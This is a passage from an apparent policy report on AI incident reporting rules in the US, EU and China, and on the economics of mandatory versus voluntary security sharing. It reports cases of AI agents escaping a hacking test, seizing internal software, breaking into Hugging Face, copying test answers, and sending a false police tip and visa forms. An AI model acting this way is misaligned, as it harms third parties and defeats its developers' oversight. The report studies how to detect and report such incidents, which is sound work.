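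The Chinese measures cover incidents caused by human error and software faults as well as attacks, so a break-in that an agent committed by accident at a Chinese company would fall under them if the damage was large enough. They also require companies to write incident reporting into contracts with the firms that maintain or secure their systems. Neither SB 53 nor Article 55 contains a comparable clause for contractors such as Irregular, the company that built the test environments behind Anthropic's break-ins. Companies in China report to regulators and police, but the measures contain no general duty to warn other companies that might be attacked.

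### The federal reporting law that has not started

Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022, but companies still need not report anything, because CISA's detailed rule is not yet in force.

CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 that would require companies to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. They would also have to send prompt updates whenever they learned something substantial, until they had fully resolved the incident (National Law Review, 2026). Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) reports that CISA estimated the rule would cover about 316,000 entities. In the proposal, CISA predicted about 210,000 reports over 11 years, at a cost of $2.6 billion, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion and the government the rest. Industry's share comes to about $4,400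 per covered entity over the whole period. Even if no entity reported twice, at least a third would never file a report, so much of industry's cost would come from reading the rule and preparing for it.

CISA has repeatedly missed its deadlines for the final rule. Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) reports that the agency missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and then its own target of May 2026. CISA planned public meetings for March and April, but the Department of Homeland Security's funding lapsed, and the meetings took place in June, with more than 1,200 participants. The next target for publishing the rule was September, but CISA did not send it to the White House for review until 1 October.

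The rule was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk (2026). Such a review normally takes up to 90 days, which would end on 30 December, but the White House can extend it. National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027, but MeriTalk says the final provisions and the effective date are both unknown.

Much of the delay is about scope. Companies complained about the number of businesses covered, the cost, and overlap with rules that other agencies already enforce. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told reporters that fitting the rule to existing requirements had received a lot of attention, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The proposal would already reduce overlap by letting a company that has reported to another federal agency skip a second report to CISA, provided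 the two agencies had agreed to share substantially similar information.

Whether the rule will apply to AI developers depends on the final definition of a "covered entity". The 2024 proposal would include any organisation in one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that is larger than a small business. Information technology is one of those sectors, though AI has no sector of its own. The proposal would also cover companies of any size that supply IT to the federal government. Under that wording, OpenAI, Anthropic and the large cloud providers would almost certainly have to report. However, the proposal takes its sector descriptions from older government plans, and Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that many of these plans date from 2015 and were not meant to define who is regulated. CISA may narrow the definition in response to complaints, and a smaller company that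 trains models but sells nothing to the government could then fall outside it.

CIRCIA's threshold for reporting is much lower than California's. National Law Review describes a reportable incident as one that actually jeopardises an information system or the information on it without lawful authority and has a substantial effect. Losing control of confidential information can be enough. The theft of model weights would probably qualify even if nobody used them to cause harm, which would make CIRCIA the first general US law to require a report of such a theft.

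It would help less with the stolen login in the first section. The cloud provider and the repository each blocked a login attempt without suffering a substantial loss. At the developer, an intruder got in for four minutes and opened one list of files, and the developer's lawyers might well decide that this was not substantial either. Then nobody would have had to report any of the three entries that mattered in combination.

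If a company failed to report, CISA could demand information, issue a subpoena and then go to court. A security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) called these powers a "shift" for the agency. The proposal would also require companies to keep records about an incident for two years. CISA must pass reports to other relevant federal agencies within 24 hours and publish anonymised findings every quarter, so other defenders would receive at least a summary.

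For now, CISA relies on voluntary reports and on reports from federal agencies, which are required to file them. On 9 November it introduced a more detailed reporting form that uses MITRE ATT&CK, a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods. According to MeriTalk, the common terms should help CISA notice when apparently unrelated reports describe the same campaign.

### A White House order without a penalty

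The broadest demand on AI developers in the United States came from the White House, not a legislature. On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the false police tip and the visa forms, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". President Trump had set up the force, a group of senior officials, five days earlier to coordinate AI policy. Its name follows his instruction that the government call AI "super intelligence". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) contains the full statement, which also tells companies to cooperate with the police, repair the damage and prevent a repeat.

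On its face, this covers everything the state laws leave out. It has no injury threshold and doesn't require proof of deception. It would have covered the 20 incomplete visa applications, which hurt nobody and involved no break-in. Neither SB 53 nor CIRCIA's proposed rule would have made them reportable.

But the statement cites no law that gives the force power to impose such a duty. Federal agencies can generally compel private companies only under authority from Congress, normally by issuing a regulation or an order to a particular company rather than a statement to the press. Curi and colleagues found nothing in the statement about how officials would enforce the demand or what penalty a company would face for not reporting.

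The force pointed to a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading developers, apparently the accord they signed at the White House in late September. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but its commitments are voluntary. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) lists them as internal controls, internal monitoring teams, outside auditors and an independent committee, which the companies want to convene by 31 January 2027. The list does not include a duty to tell the government about incidents.

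Jay Clayton, the head of the force, has treated the question as open. In an interview on 17 October, eight days after the statement, he used the visa forms as an example of why the force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Officials would probably not still be considering a mandate if they already had one. The force has 120 days to send recommendations to the president (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), a period that ends in the first half of February 2027.

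Officials can still pressure a company that ignores them. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers, is one of the force's leaders. If a developer publicly promised to disclose incidents and then hid one, the commission could argue that the promise was deceptive. Agencies could also write reporting duties into their contracts for AI services. Private lawsuits are a less certain source of pressure. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but that experts doubt whether US law covers agents acting on their own.

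On 12 November the task force met again, and an administration official told Bloomberg that the administration had asked agencies to limit companies' liability for security incidents for 12 months to encourage them to report. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays the Bloomberg report, describes this as a move away from threats of punishment. The official spoke anonymously, and a request to agencies is not yet a legal promise to companies. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that Emil Michael, the Defense Department official in charge of designing the reporting process, described progress at the same meeting on national standards for developers' incident reports, so a month after the demand, companies still had no final account of what to report or how.

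The best definition so far comes from ten practices for handling incidents while training and testing AI agents, which NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published on 16 October. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) sets out the two new terms they use. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits or safeguards its operator had set. A "control near-miss" does not compromise them but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. Hoefer explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in ordinary cybersecurity a computer system is the target, and that a control incident counts even if nobody outside the company is affected.

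This definition fits the events of 2026 far better than the states' definition does. The document's examples include unauthorised messages to outsiders, and the false tip to the Philadelphia police was such a message. The agencies exclude actions that an attacker caused, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent read. A developer would have to find out whether an attacker caused an incident before it knew which rules applied, and it often won't know the cause in the first hours of an investigation.

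These practices are voluntary, however. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says that developers should meet any legal duties they have and also share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST and the National Security Agency. Where appropriate, they should also tell the public as early as feasible.

### The Hugging Face breach under each law

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so three of the four situations in the state definition do not apply. Arnold and Llerena analyze the fourth, deception, which requires that three conditions all be met.

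The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls. OpenAI's agents got past restrictions and tried to complete their test with stolen answers. This looks like cheating, but they may have just used every means available to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI's August report showed that agents had taken over a piece of internal software and used an unsanctioned message board, so there is now little doubt that they got round controls. It is still arguable whether they did so by deception, since an agent can break a rule without concealing it.

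The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to produce it. OpenAI was testing its models when the breach occurred, but Arnold and Llerena think the exception for such tests probably does not apply, because this test was meant to measure hacking ability in a closed environment. As far as outsiders know, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company.

Finally, the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest requirement to meet. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk a little, and a breach with limited financial harm is far less severe than 50 deaths.

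Arnold and Llerena may be slightly too pessimistic here. California's definition of catastrophic risk mentions a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and one that evades its developer's control. The breach was a small example of both. An official could reasonably argue that it showed the risk was greater than people had thought, but a company's lawyer could just as reasonably answer that the statute requires a danger of mass casualties or enormous damage, and that copying test answers is not evidence of one. The company decides first whether to report, and the state may never learn enough to dispute that decision. So Arnold and Llerena's more basic objection holds. A developer often cannot know whether an incident involved deception or greater risk until someone has investigated, yet the report is supposed to prompt that investigation.

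If OpenAI had decided that the breach qualified, California's deadline would have been 4 August, because the company linked the attack to its agents on 20 July. (New York's 72-hour deadline would have been 23 July, but its law was not yet in force.) OpenAI's public statement of 21 July already contained most of what California's short form requires, so the state would have gained almost nothing from a report.

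A report about the earlier warnings would have been more useful. OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet around 26 May. If that had counted as a critical safety incident, a report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. But as far as is known, those agents had not yet attacked an outside company, so it would have been even harder to argue that they demonstrated a catastrophic risk. The state trigger is therefore least likely to apply to such early warnings.

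OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, whose rules would probably have produced a better report. A cyberattack involving a signatory's model falls most naturally under the five-day deadline, so OpenAI would have had until 25 July to tell the AI Office. Its first update would have been due about four weeks later, close to 26 August, when it published its full account. The main difference would have been in the contents, because signatories must eventually include connected near misses. The AI Office could therefore have expected to hear about the warnings of May and June whether or not OpenAI chose to publish them.

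But one of the models in the attack was unreleased, and the AI Act mainly regulates models that a company has placed on the European market. Its preamble says that the duties should not apply to a company's own model if its use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. A break-in at another company is hard to call purely internal, but OpenAI could have argued that the test itself was internal. The rules would apply more clearly to the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI was offering it in the EU at the time. The Commission also could not fine anyone under Article 55 until 2 August, so OpenAI would have risked little in July by reading the rules narrowly.

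Hugging Face's position is simpler, because cybersecurity laws are written for victims. If its hosting business counts as a cloud service under NIS2, and the breach was significant, it would have had to warn a European authority within 24 hours of detecting the intruder and send a fuller notification within 72. It detected the intruder between 13 and 15 July, so CIRCIA's proposed rule would have given it until between 16 and 18 July to tell CISA, assuming it was too large to count as a small business. Hugging Face went public on 16 July, having already told law enforcement, so the American rule would have changed whom it told more than when. Neither report could have named OpenAI, because Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken in.

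OpenAI would have had no duty under CIRCIA to report the damage at Hugging Face. The proposed rule requires a company to report harm to its own systems, or to its own data at a supplier, but not harm that its software causes to others.

OpenAI might have had to report an earlier event. On 5 July, responders discovered that its agents had used an unknown flaw to take administrator control of internal software at the company. If a criminal had done this, OpenAI would have had to decide whether the effect was substantial and, if so, tell CISA by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Because the intruders were its own agents, it would also have had to decide whether they had acted "without lawful authority". OpenAI had authorised the test but not the takeover. The 2024 proposal exempts good-faith security work that a system's owner has asked for, but its drafters were presumably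 thinking of human testers who stay within their instructions.

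## The case for compulsory reporting and sharing

Most of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026 comes from companies that chose to publish it, and the laws in force would have required them to disclose very little of it. Supporters of compulsion think voluntary disclosure will fail even if every company is honest, because reporting burdens the company that does it while most of the benefit goes to others.

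### The free-rider problem

Suppose five AI developers each have one security incident a year. Reporting an incident costs the company that had it $3 million in lawyers' fees, staff time and lost customers, but saves each of the other four $1 million because they can fix the same weakness before anyone exploits it. In this invented example, each report leaves the group $1 million better off. The company that reports bears the whole cost and gets none of the savings from its own report, so it won't report voluntarily.

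The table shows what one company gains or loses, in millions of dollars, depending on what the other four do.

| | The other four report | The other four stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| It reports | 4 − 3 = 1 | −3 |
| It stays silent | 4 | 0 |

In both columns, a company does $3 million better by staying silent, so all five stay silent and get nothing, although each would be $1 million better off if they all reported. Such a company can sincerely want a law that forces it to report, as long as the law also applies to its rivals.

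A fine changes the choice only if it makes silence more expensive than reporting. If the authorities discover one unreported incident in five, a silent company expects to pay a fifth of the fine, so the fine must exceed $15 million to outweigh the $3 million cost of reporting. At the same detection rate, California's maximum penalty of $1 million amounts to an expected fine of $200,000, which would sway only a company whose report costs less than that. Customers may also punish a company caught hiding a breach. If that cost the company another $10 million, a fine above $5 million would be enough.

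The incidents of 2026 include one clear case of a disclosure benefiting somebody else. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched its own records and found three break-ins, and OpenAI gained nothing from that search. But the example's prediction that nobody reports unaided is too strong, because Anthropic published its break-ins even though neither of the two victims it had reached by then had noticed anything. It may have feared a leak, or valued a reputation for candour more than the example assumes. Supporters of compulsion can fairly reply that nobody can count the companies that chose not to publish.

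The $1 million benefit is also an assumption. If the weakness is specific to one company's test setup, the others learn little from a report about it. If each of them saved only $500,000, the report would cost more than it saved, and a law requiring it would leave the group poorer.

### What the economic models add

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) formalized the free-rider argument in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*. In their model, companies that share information can reach the same level of security for less money, which benefits both them and society. Each company also cuts its own security spending because it can rely on the others' work, so the overall level of security may rise or fall. Without some incentive to share as agreed, each company takes the others' information and withholds its own. A fine, a subsidy, or a club that expels members who never contribute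 would all fit the model as incentives.

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models companies that compete for the same customers. In the model, a company that shares more has reason to spend more on security, and vice versa. The gains are larger for big companies and for those whose products are close substitutes. Both conditions describe the leading AI developers fairly well, so rivalry may be a weaker excuse for not sharing than it sounds. The model also contradicts the earlier finding that companies that share spend less on security. Which result better fits AI probably depends on whether customers consider a developer's security when they choose an AI model.

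*The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2016) offers less support for compulsion. It models a legal duty to report breaches to an authority. Companies gain little by reporting, so the authority has to audit them and penalize those that fail to report. But an auditor who finds an unreported breach cannot tell whether the company hid it or never noticed it.

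Under the earlier figures, a developer that has ten incidents, notices five and reports all five incurs $15 million in costs. If auditors then find one of the five it missed, it is fined another $15 million, so half of its bill is a penalty for not knowing about an incident. If the law instead excuses ignorance, a developer that never looks for incidents pays nothing. Even with optimistic assumptions about how much the reports reduce losses, Laube and Böhme found it difficult to set a penalty at which the reporting duty did more good than harm.

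All three papers rely on assumptions about how companies behave, and none includes data on AI developers. Still, the problem of ignorance applies especially to AI. Anthropic held transcripts of its break-ins for months before anyone read them, and a law that punished only deliberate silence would have made leaving them unread the safest choice. Arnold and Llerena identify the same problem in risk assessments. If a company has to report only what an assessment finds, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company has a reason to do fewer or worse ones. They would therefore combine any reporting duty with minimum standards for assessments.

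### What is different about AI

Outsiders find many of the flaws in ordinary software, since they can buy or download a product and test it whether or not its maker approves. But they can't test an AI model that its developer hasn't released, and they may not know the model exists.

Arnold and Llerena consider developers' internal use of unreleased models perhaps the most important reason to change the law. They describe the Hugging Face breach, which involved two models, one of them unreleased, as the first known autonomous cyber incident carried out by systems the public could not yet use. They expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, and often to run them with fewer safeguards than the public versions have, especially when testing their capabilities. If developers also use these models to speed up their research, the gap between what insiders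 and outsiders know could widen. Arnold and Llerena want transparency laws to focus less on release and more on what developers run internally.

This argument holds even without free riding, because a developer with no competitors would still know things that nobody else could check. Outsiders can sometimes see the damage, as Hugging Face did, without being able to tell which model caused it.

Arnold and Llerena's complaint that candid companies attract more scrutiny than silent ones also fits what happened to Anthropic, whose disclosure brought repeated questions from a congressman's office. A developer that had never searched its transcripts would have had no such questions to answer. If every developer had to report, a report would no longer single anyone out, and candid companies would face less extra scrutiny. They would still face some unless every developer also had to search, because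 those that searched hardest would report the most.

Voluntary disclosure is weakest for near misses, because publishing one makes a company look careless for no obvious gain. Yet other defenders might learn as much from a near miss as from a successful attack, since the two may use the same method and differ only by luck.

Insurers also have reasons to want incident data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of the risk from AI agents falls under existing cyber and liability policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. In one survey it cites, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the mismatch is only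 suggestive. A bigger worry for insurers is that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments. A defect at one of them could lead many customers to file claims at once, and an insurer's own past claims would give little warning of it.

Trout and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure for severe incidents, modelled on the US stock-market rules for cyber incidents, and a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST for less serious ones. They also suggest that insurers could require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. Insurers could impose this by contract without a new law, but it would apply only to companies that buy the insurance and make such a claim.

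However, they also say that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a year-old loss record describes agents that could handle tasks about an eighth as long as today's. Such records would be a poor basis for setting prices, but they could still show which safeguards failed and why, particularly if they were shared quickly.

Cloud customers face a similar shortage of information. In 2024, Microsoft and Google said they would publish CVE entries for critical flaws in their cloud services, but the Atlantic Council notes that these are only some of the flaws and that judging severity is subjective. The providers' choices about what to disclose therefore distort the public data on cloud flaws. The Council adds that the organisations building the most consequential AI systems cannot demand transparency from the cloud providers they rely on.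 This is probably truer of a small developer than of OpenAI, whose business a provider would not want to lose.

The Council's brief argues for both incentives and mandates. It suggests writing specific duties for cloud providers into CIRCIA's final rule and the British bill. It also suggests reviving the Cyber Safety Review Board and giving it the power to demand evidence. The board was a federal panel that investigated major breaches until the government dissolved it in early 2025.

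### What the federal proposals would require

In June 2026, Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office complained in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the United States had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong" with advanced AI. Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Commerce Department would decide which models and developers the bill covered.

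The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) has by far the broadest triggers of the federal proposals. Developers would have to report a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or get into systems without permission, as well as thefts of model weights and attempted thefts with a credible chance of success. They would also have to report certain abilities, even if nothing had gone wrong, including the ability to speed up serious cyberattacks, weapons development or AI research itself. A developer whose models keep getting better at hacking could have to file a report with the department for nearly every new model.

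Moran's bill also covers some near misses. A developer would have to report an event that would probably have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety but was prevented by something other than the developer's own safeguards. The bill gives luck and the conduct of a third party as examples. The clause would not apply to events that the developer's own safeguards stopped. This keeps the number of reports down, but the department would hear less about which safeguards work.

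This bill would probably have required OpenAI to report the early warnings that preceded the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet around 26 May. The bill allows seven days, so a report would have been due around 2 June, more than five weeks before the attack. The bill exempts behaviour that a test was designed to produce, but OpenAI had not designed its tests to send agents onto the internet. The weakness is again that the duty begins only when the developer knows or reasonably believes that something reportable has happened. The OpenAI staff who let testing continue after June's alert might not have recognised the events in May as reportable.

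The bill pairs this duty with an unusually strong safe harbour. Courts could not admit a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and federal, state and local governments could not use it to regulate or punish that company, except for breaking the reporting law itself. The company would remain liable for the underlying incident if it were proved from other evidence. These protections reduce the cost of reporting. In the worked example, if they cut it from $3 million to $1 million, the necessary fine would fall from $15 million to $5 million. The drawback is that officials who learned of a dangerous practice from a report could not use that report to regulate the company, although they could still act to prevent a risk to public safety.

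The *FRONTIER Act*, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House with Democrat Lori Trahan on 23 July 2026, stays closer to the state laws. It keeps their four kinds of "critical safety incident" but no longer requires death or injury for two of them, unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control. A company would therefore have to report that a foreign government had stolen its model's weights even if nobody was hurt. The deception clause still requires "materially increased catastrophic risk", the condition that Arnold and Llerena thought hardest to meet. The bill does not define loss of control, so a company could argue about whether agents that got onto the internet had escaped its control or merely broken a rule.

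Reports would go within 72 hours to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. An earlier draft, which Rep. Lori Trahan's office summarised, allowed 15 days. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, judged the shorter deadline "probably a good call" after the events of that week.

The FRONTIER Act goes further than Moran's bill on unreleased models. Large developers would have to send the under secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models at least every three months, unless the two agreed on another schedule. The under secretary would therefore hear about internal models even when no one had recognised an incident. Members of the public, presumably including a developer's own employees, could also file confidential reports.

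Both bills also include the inspections that Laube and Böhme think a reporting duty needs. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department inspect records and summon witnesses. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Those frameworks must cover how developers identify and respond to critical incidents, so an auditor might notice that a company had no working method of finding incidents, which matters more than catching a single missed report.

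Their maximum penalties are also much higher than California's, because each day of a continuing violation counts separately. In the worked example, silence has to cost more than $15 million. Penalties at Moran's limit of $2 million a day would pass that on the eighth day, and penalties at the FRONTIER Act's limit of $1 million a day would pass it on the sixteenth. Officials could ask for far less than these maximums.

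A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, is mainly about the power to shut down AI systems, but would also require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems offered to third parties and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach, which came just before the bill, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might well not have covered it.

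### What the developers propose

Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill that would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would regularly review each developer and would also have to report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours. The evaluators' duty is useful because it does not depend on the developer's willingness to come forward. The policy framework behind the draft would cover only developers that build very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

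OpenAI called for mandatory national AI safety rules on 9 September, Reuters reported, seven weeks after its first statement on Hugging Face. One explanation is that, as in the free-rider example, every company gains from a rule that binds all of them. A less flattering explanation is that large developers want one set of federal rules instead of several state ones, and can afford to comply more easily than smaller rivals. Either motive would lead to the same lobbying, so the lobbying is weak evidence for either explanation.

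Pressure also comes from outside the industry. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes proposals from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, that include mandatory incident reporting.

### State law and the bills' prospects

The proposals differ sharply on what should happen to the state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act's pre-emption clause is meant to override state laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could not impose new substantive duties on AI developers in incident reporting, outside auditing or transparency about catastrophic risk. State attorneys general could still request the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal law.

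| Proposal | Main triggers | Who receives reports | State reporting laws | Status at 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Evading control, weight theft, dangerous abilities, some near misses | Commerce Department, which informs congressional leaders | No general override | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as introduced | Access to weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm, some deception | Under secretary at Commerce; state attorneys general who opt in | Overridden | Pending in committee |
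| Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act | Broader than the original | No bill text yet | Stricter laws survive | Outline published 19 November |
| Anthropic's draft | "Major safety incidents" | Commerce Department | Some overridden | Private draft |

The case for pre-emption is that a developer should not have to explain one incident to several governments under several definitions. The bill's sponsors want uniform standards to avoid a "patchwork", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An economist for a tech trade group also estimates that overriding state AI laws in general would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is added tax revenue, which he attributes to faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the trade group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's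 *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It is very weak evidence of the cost of incident reports, which only a handful of frontier developers would file.

Pre-emption would not weaken reporting requirements at first, because the FRONTIER Act's triggers are wider than those in the state laws, and its deadline is as short as New York's and shorter than California's. But if the federal definition later turned out to miss an important kind of incident, states could not fill the gap. Congress would have to amend the law, and it has so far moved more slowly than the states. Trahan's revision responds to this by overriding only the weaker state laws, and Lieu has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling.

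None of these proposals is close to becoming law. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* lists Moran's bill as introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti says Obernolte hopes the House will pass one of the summer's AI bills before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed both chambers by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

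Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in frontier safety but considers the timing and scope of any law uncertain because the White House will remain Republican.

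### Compelled sharing between competitors

Hardly anyone argues for making AI companies share threat intelligence with their competitors. Almost every mandate proposed here would send information to the government. Trout and colleagues and the Atlantic Council both want a sharing centre for the AI industry, but they describe it alongside CISA 2015, the law that protects voluntary sharing. Arnold and Llerena come closest to compelled sharing. Under their plan, companies would have to report to the government, which could then choose whether to pass the information on to vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, to the public.

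This is a problem for the free-rider argument, because all of the benefit in the worked example went to the four other companies. If a report costs $3 million and the Commerce Department never shares it, the companies gain nothing for their money. If the warning is worth $1 million to each peer, it has to reach at least four of them before their benefit exceeds the cost. The government may also benefit, by understanding the risks better or preventing harm to the public, but that is a different argument, and it depends on what officials do with the reports.

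The bills do little to get warnings to other developers. The FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary to limit access to people with a specific need to know and to send Congress and the President an anonymised summary once a year. Moran's bill lets the Commerce Department share reports with other agencies, including intelligence agencies, but does not provide for sharing them with companies. One clause leaves officials free to use a report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. An official could read that as permission to warn other developers or a model repository, but the bill does not require such warnings.

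## The case for voluntary sharing with legal protection

Supporters of voluntary sharing argue that useful warnings come early, before anyone knows whether the trouble is real. Often an analyst tells someone at another company that an odd login is probably nothing but worth a look. People are much more likely to say such things to colleagues they trust than to an authority that can fine their employer. On this view, legally required reports arrive late and contain only what the company's lawyers will approve.

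In the case of the stolen login in the first section, CIRCIA's proposed rule would not have required anyone to report the blocked attempts, but an analyst in a sharing group could have posted the address in a minute, and somebody at the other companies might have recognised it. The Congressional Research Service report *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) draws a similar contrast between voluntary sharing under the 2015 act, which runs continuously in every direction and can prevent an incident, and CIRCIA reports, which industry occasionally sends to government about events that are already over.

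A reporting duty could also discourage informal conversation between companies. If an engineer writes to a friend at a rival, "we think our agents got out last night", that message is good evidence of when the reporting deadline started to run, so a careful lawyer would tell the engineer to stop sending such messages.

If companies stay quiet because they fear legal trouble, the remedy is to protect them from it. CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) lists what a company risked before 2015 when it told others about a weakness, including exposing its secrets to competitors, attracting antitrust regulators, and being sued by its shareholders. The paper's main example is the ILOVEYOU virus of May 2000. A sharing group for banks knew about the virus hours before the government did, but did not directly alert the agencies concerned. CNAS attributes this failure to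 legal fear, but gives no evidence for that. The group may not have thought to warn the government, in which case a liability shield would not have helped.

The argument applies mainly to confidential sharing. Voluntary public statements also go through lawyers, as OpenAI's first statement on Hugging Face suggests.

### Whether protection can beat free riding

In the previous section's invented example, five developers each have one incident a year, and reporting it costs a developer $3 million but saves each of the others $1 million. This example seems to defeat the case for voluntary sharing. Legal protection lowers the cost of a report, but unless that cost falls to zero, a developer still saves money by not reporting.

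Hiding an incident becomes riskier if the five companies form a club that expels members it catches doing so. Suppose the club catches one hidden incident in five. An honest member receives $4 million a year in warnings and spends $3 million on its own report, so membership is worth $1 million a year, or $10 million over ten years. Hiding one incident saves $3 million and carries a one-in-five chance of losing that $10 million, an expected loss of $2 million, so the company still hides it.

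Now suppose legal protection cuts the cost of a report to $1 million. Hiding an incident then saves only $1 million, while membership is worth $3 million a year, or $30 million over ten years. The expected loss from hiding is $6 million, so the company reports even without the threat of a government fine. Protection both lowers the cost of reporting and raises the value of membership. With these numbers, the company reports whenever a report costs less than about $2.7 million.

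The weak point is enforcement, because the club has to catch members that hide incidents and then be willing to expel them. If a club of six developers expelled one of the largest, the others would lose the information they most wanted. The expelled company might also complain that its competitors had colluded to exclude it, which is the kind of conduct antitrust law covers. And legal protection can't remove every deterrent to reporting, since a customer who hears about a breach can still leave.

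### What the 2015 act protects

CISA 2015 lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with each other and with the government. A defensive measure detects, prevents or reduces a threat, such as a rule that blocks an address. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify hostile scanning of a network, a security flaw, a way to exploit a flaw or defeat a security control, a trick that gets a legitimate user to help the attacker, the channel through which an intruder controls a machine, or the harm an incident caused. The definition also covers other attributes of a cybersecurity threat. The address behind the stolen login and the pattern of short visits would both count as indicators.

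The liability shield stops people from suing a company for sharing or receiving indicators, provided it follows the act's rules. If a developer loses customers' data and warns its rivals how the thief got in, the customers can't sue over the warning, but they can still sue over the loss of their data.

CNAS notes that the protection against lawsuits covers information sent to the government through designated channels at the Department of Homeland Security. But AI developers' main contact in government is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is in the Commerce Department. In incident practices published in October, three agencies also asked developers to report to NIST and the National Security Agency. A developer that followed those practices might therefore lack this protection for its most sensitive reports, unless it had negotiated another kind.

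The antitrust exemption lets competitors exchange indicators and defensive measures and help each other deal with a threat. The act does not permit price-fixing, boycotts or the exchange of customer lists, so two AI developers may share an attacker's address but can't safely swap lists of unwanted customers.

Shared information is also exempt from federal and state public-records laws, a protection that Traffic Light Protocol labels don't provide. Mayer Brown (2025) adds that the act generally bars regulators from bringing a case against a company based on an indicator the company volunteered, though they may use indicators to inform new security rules.

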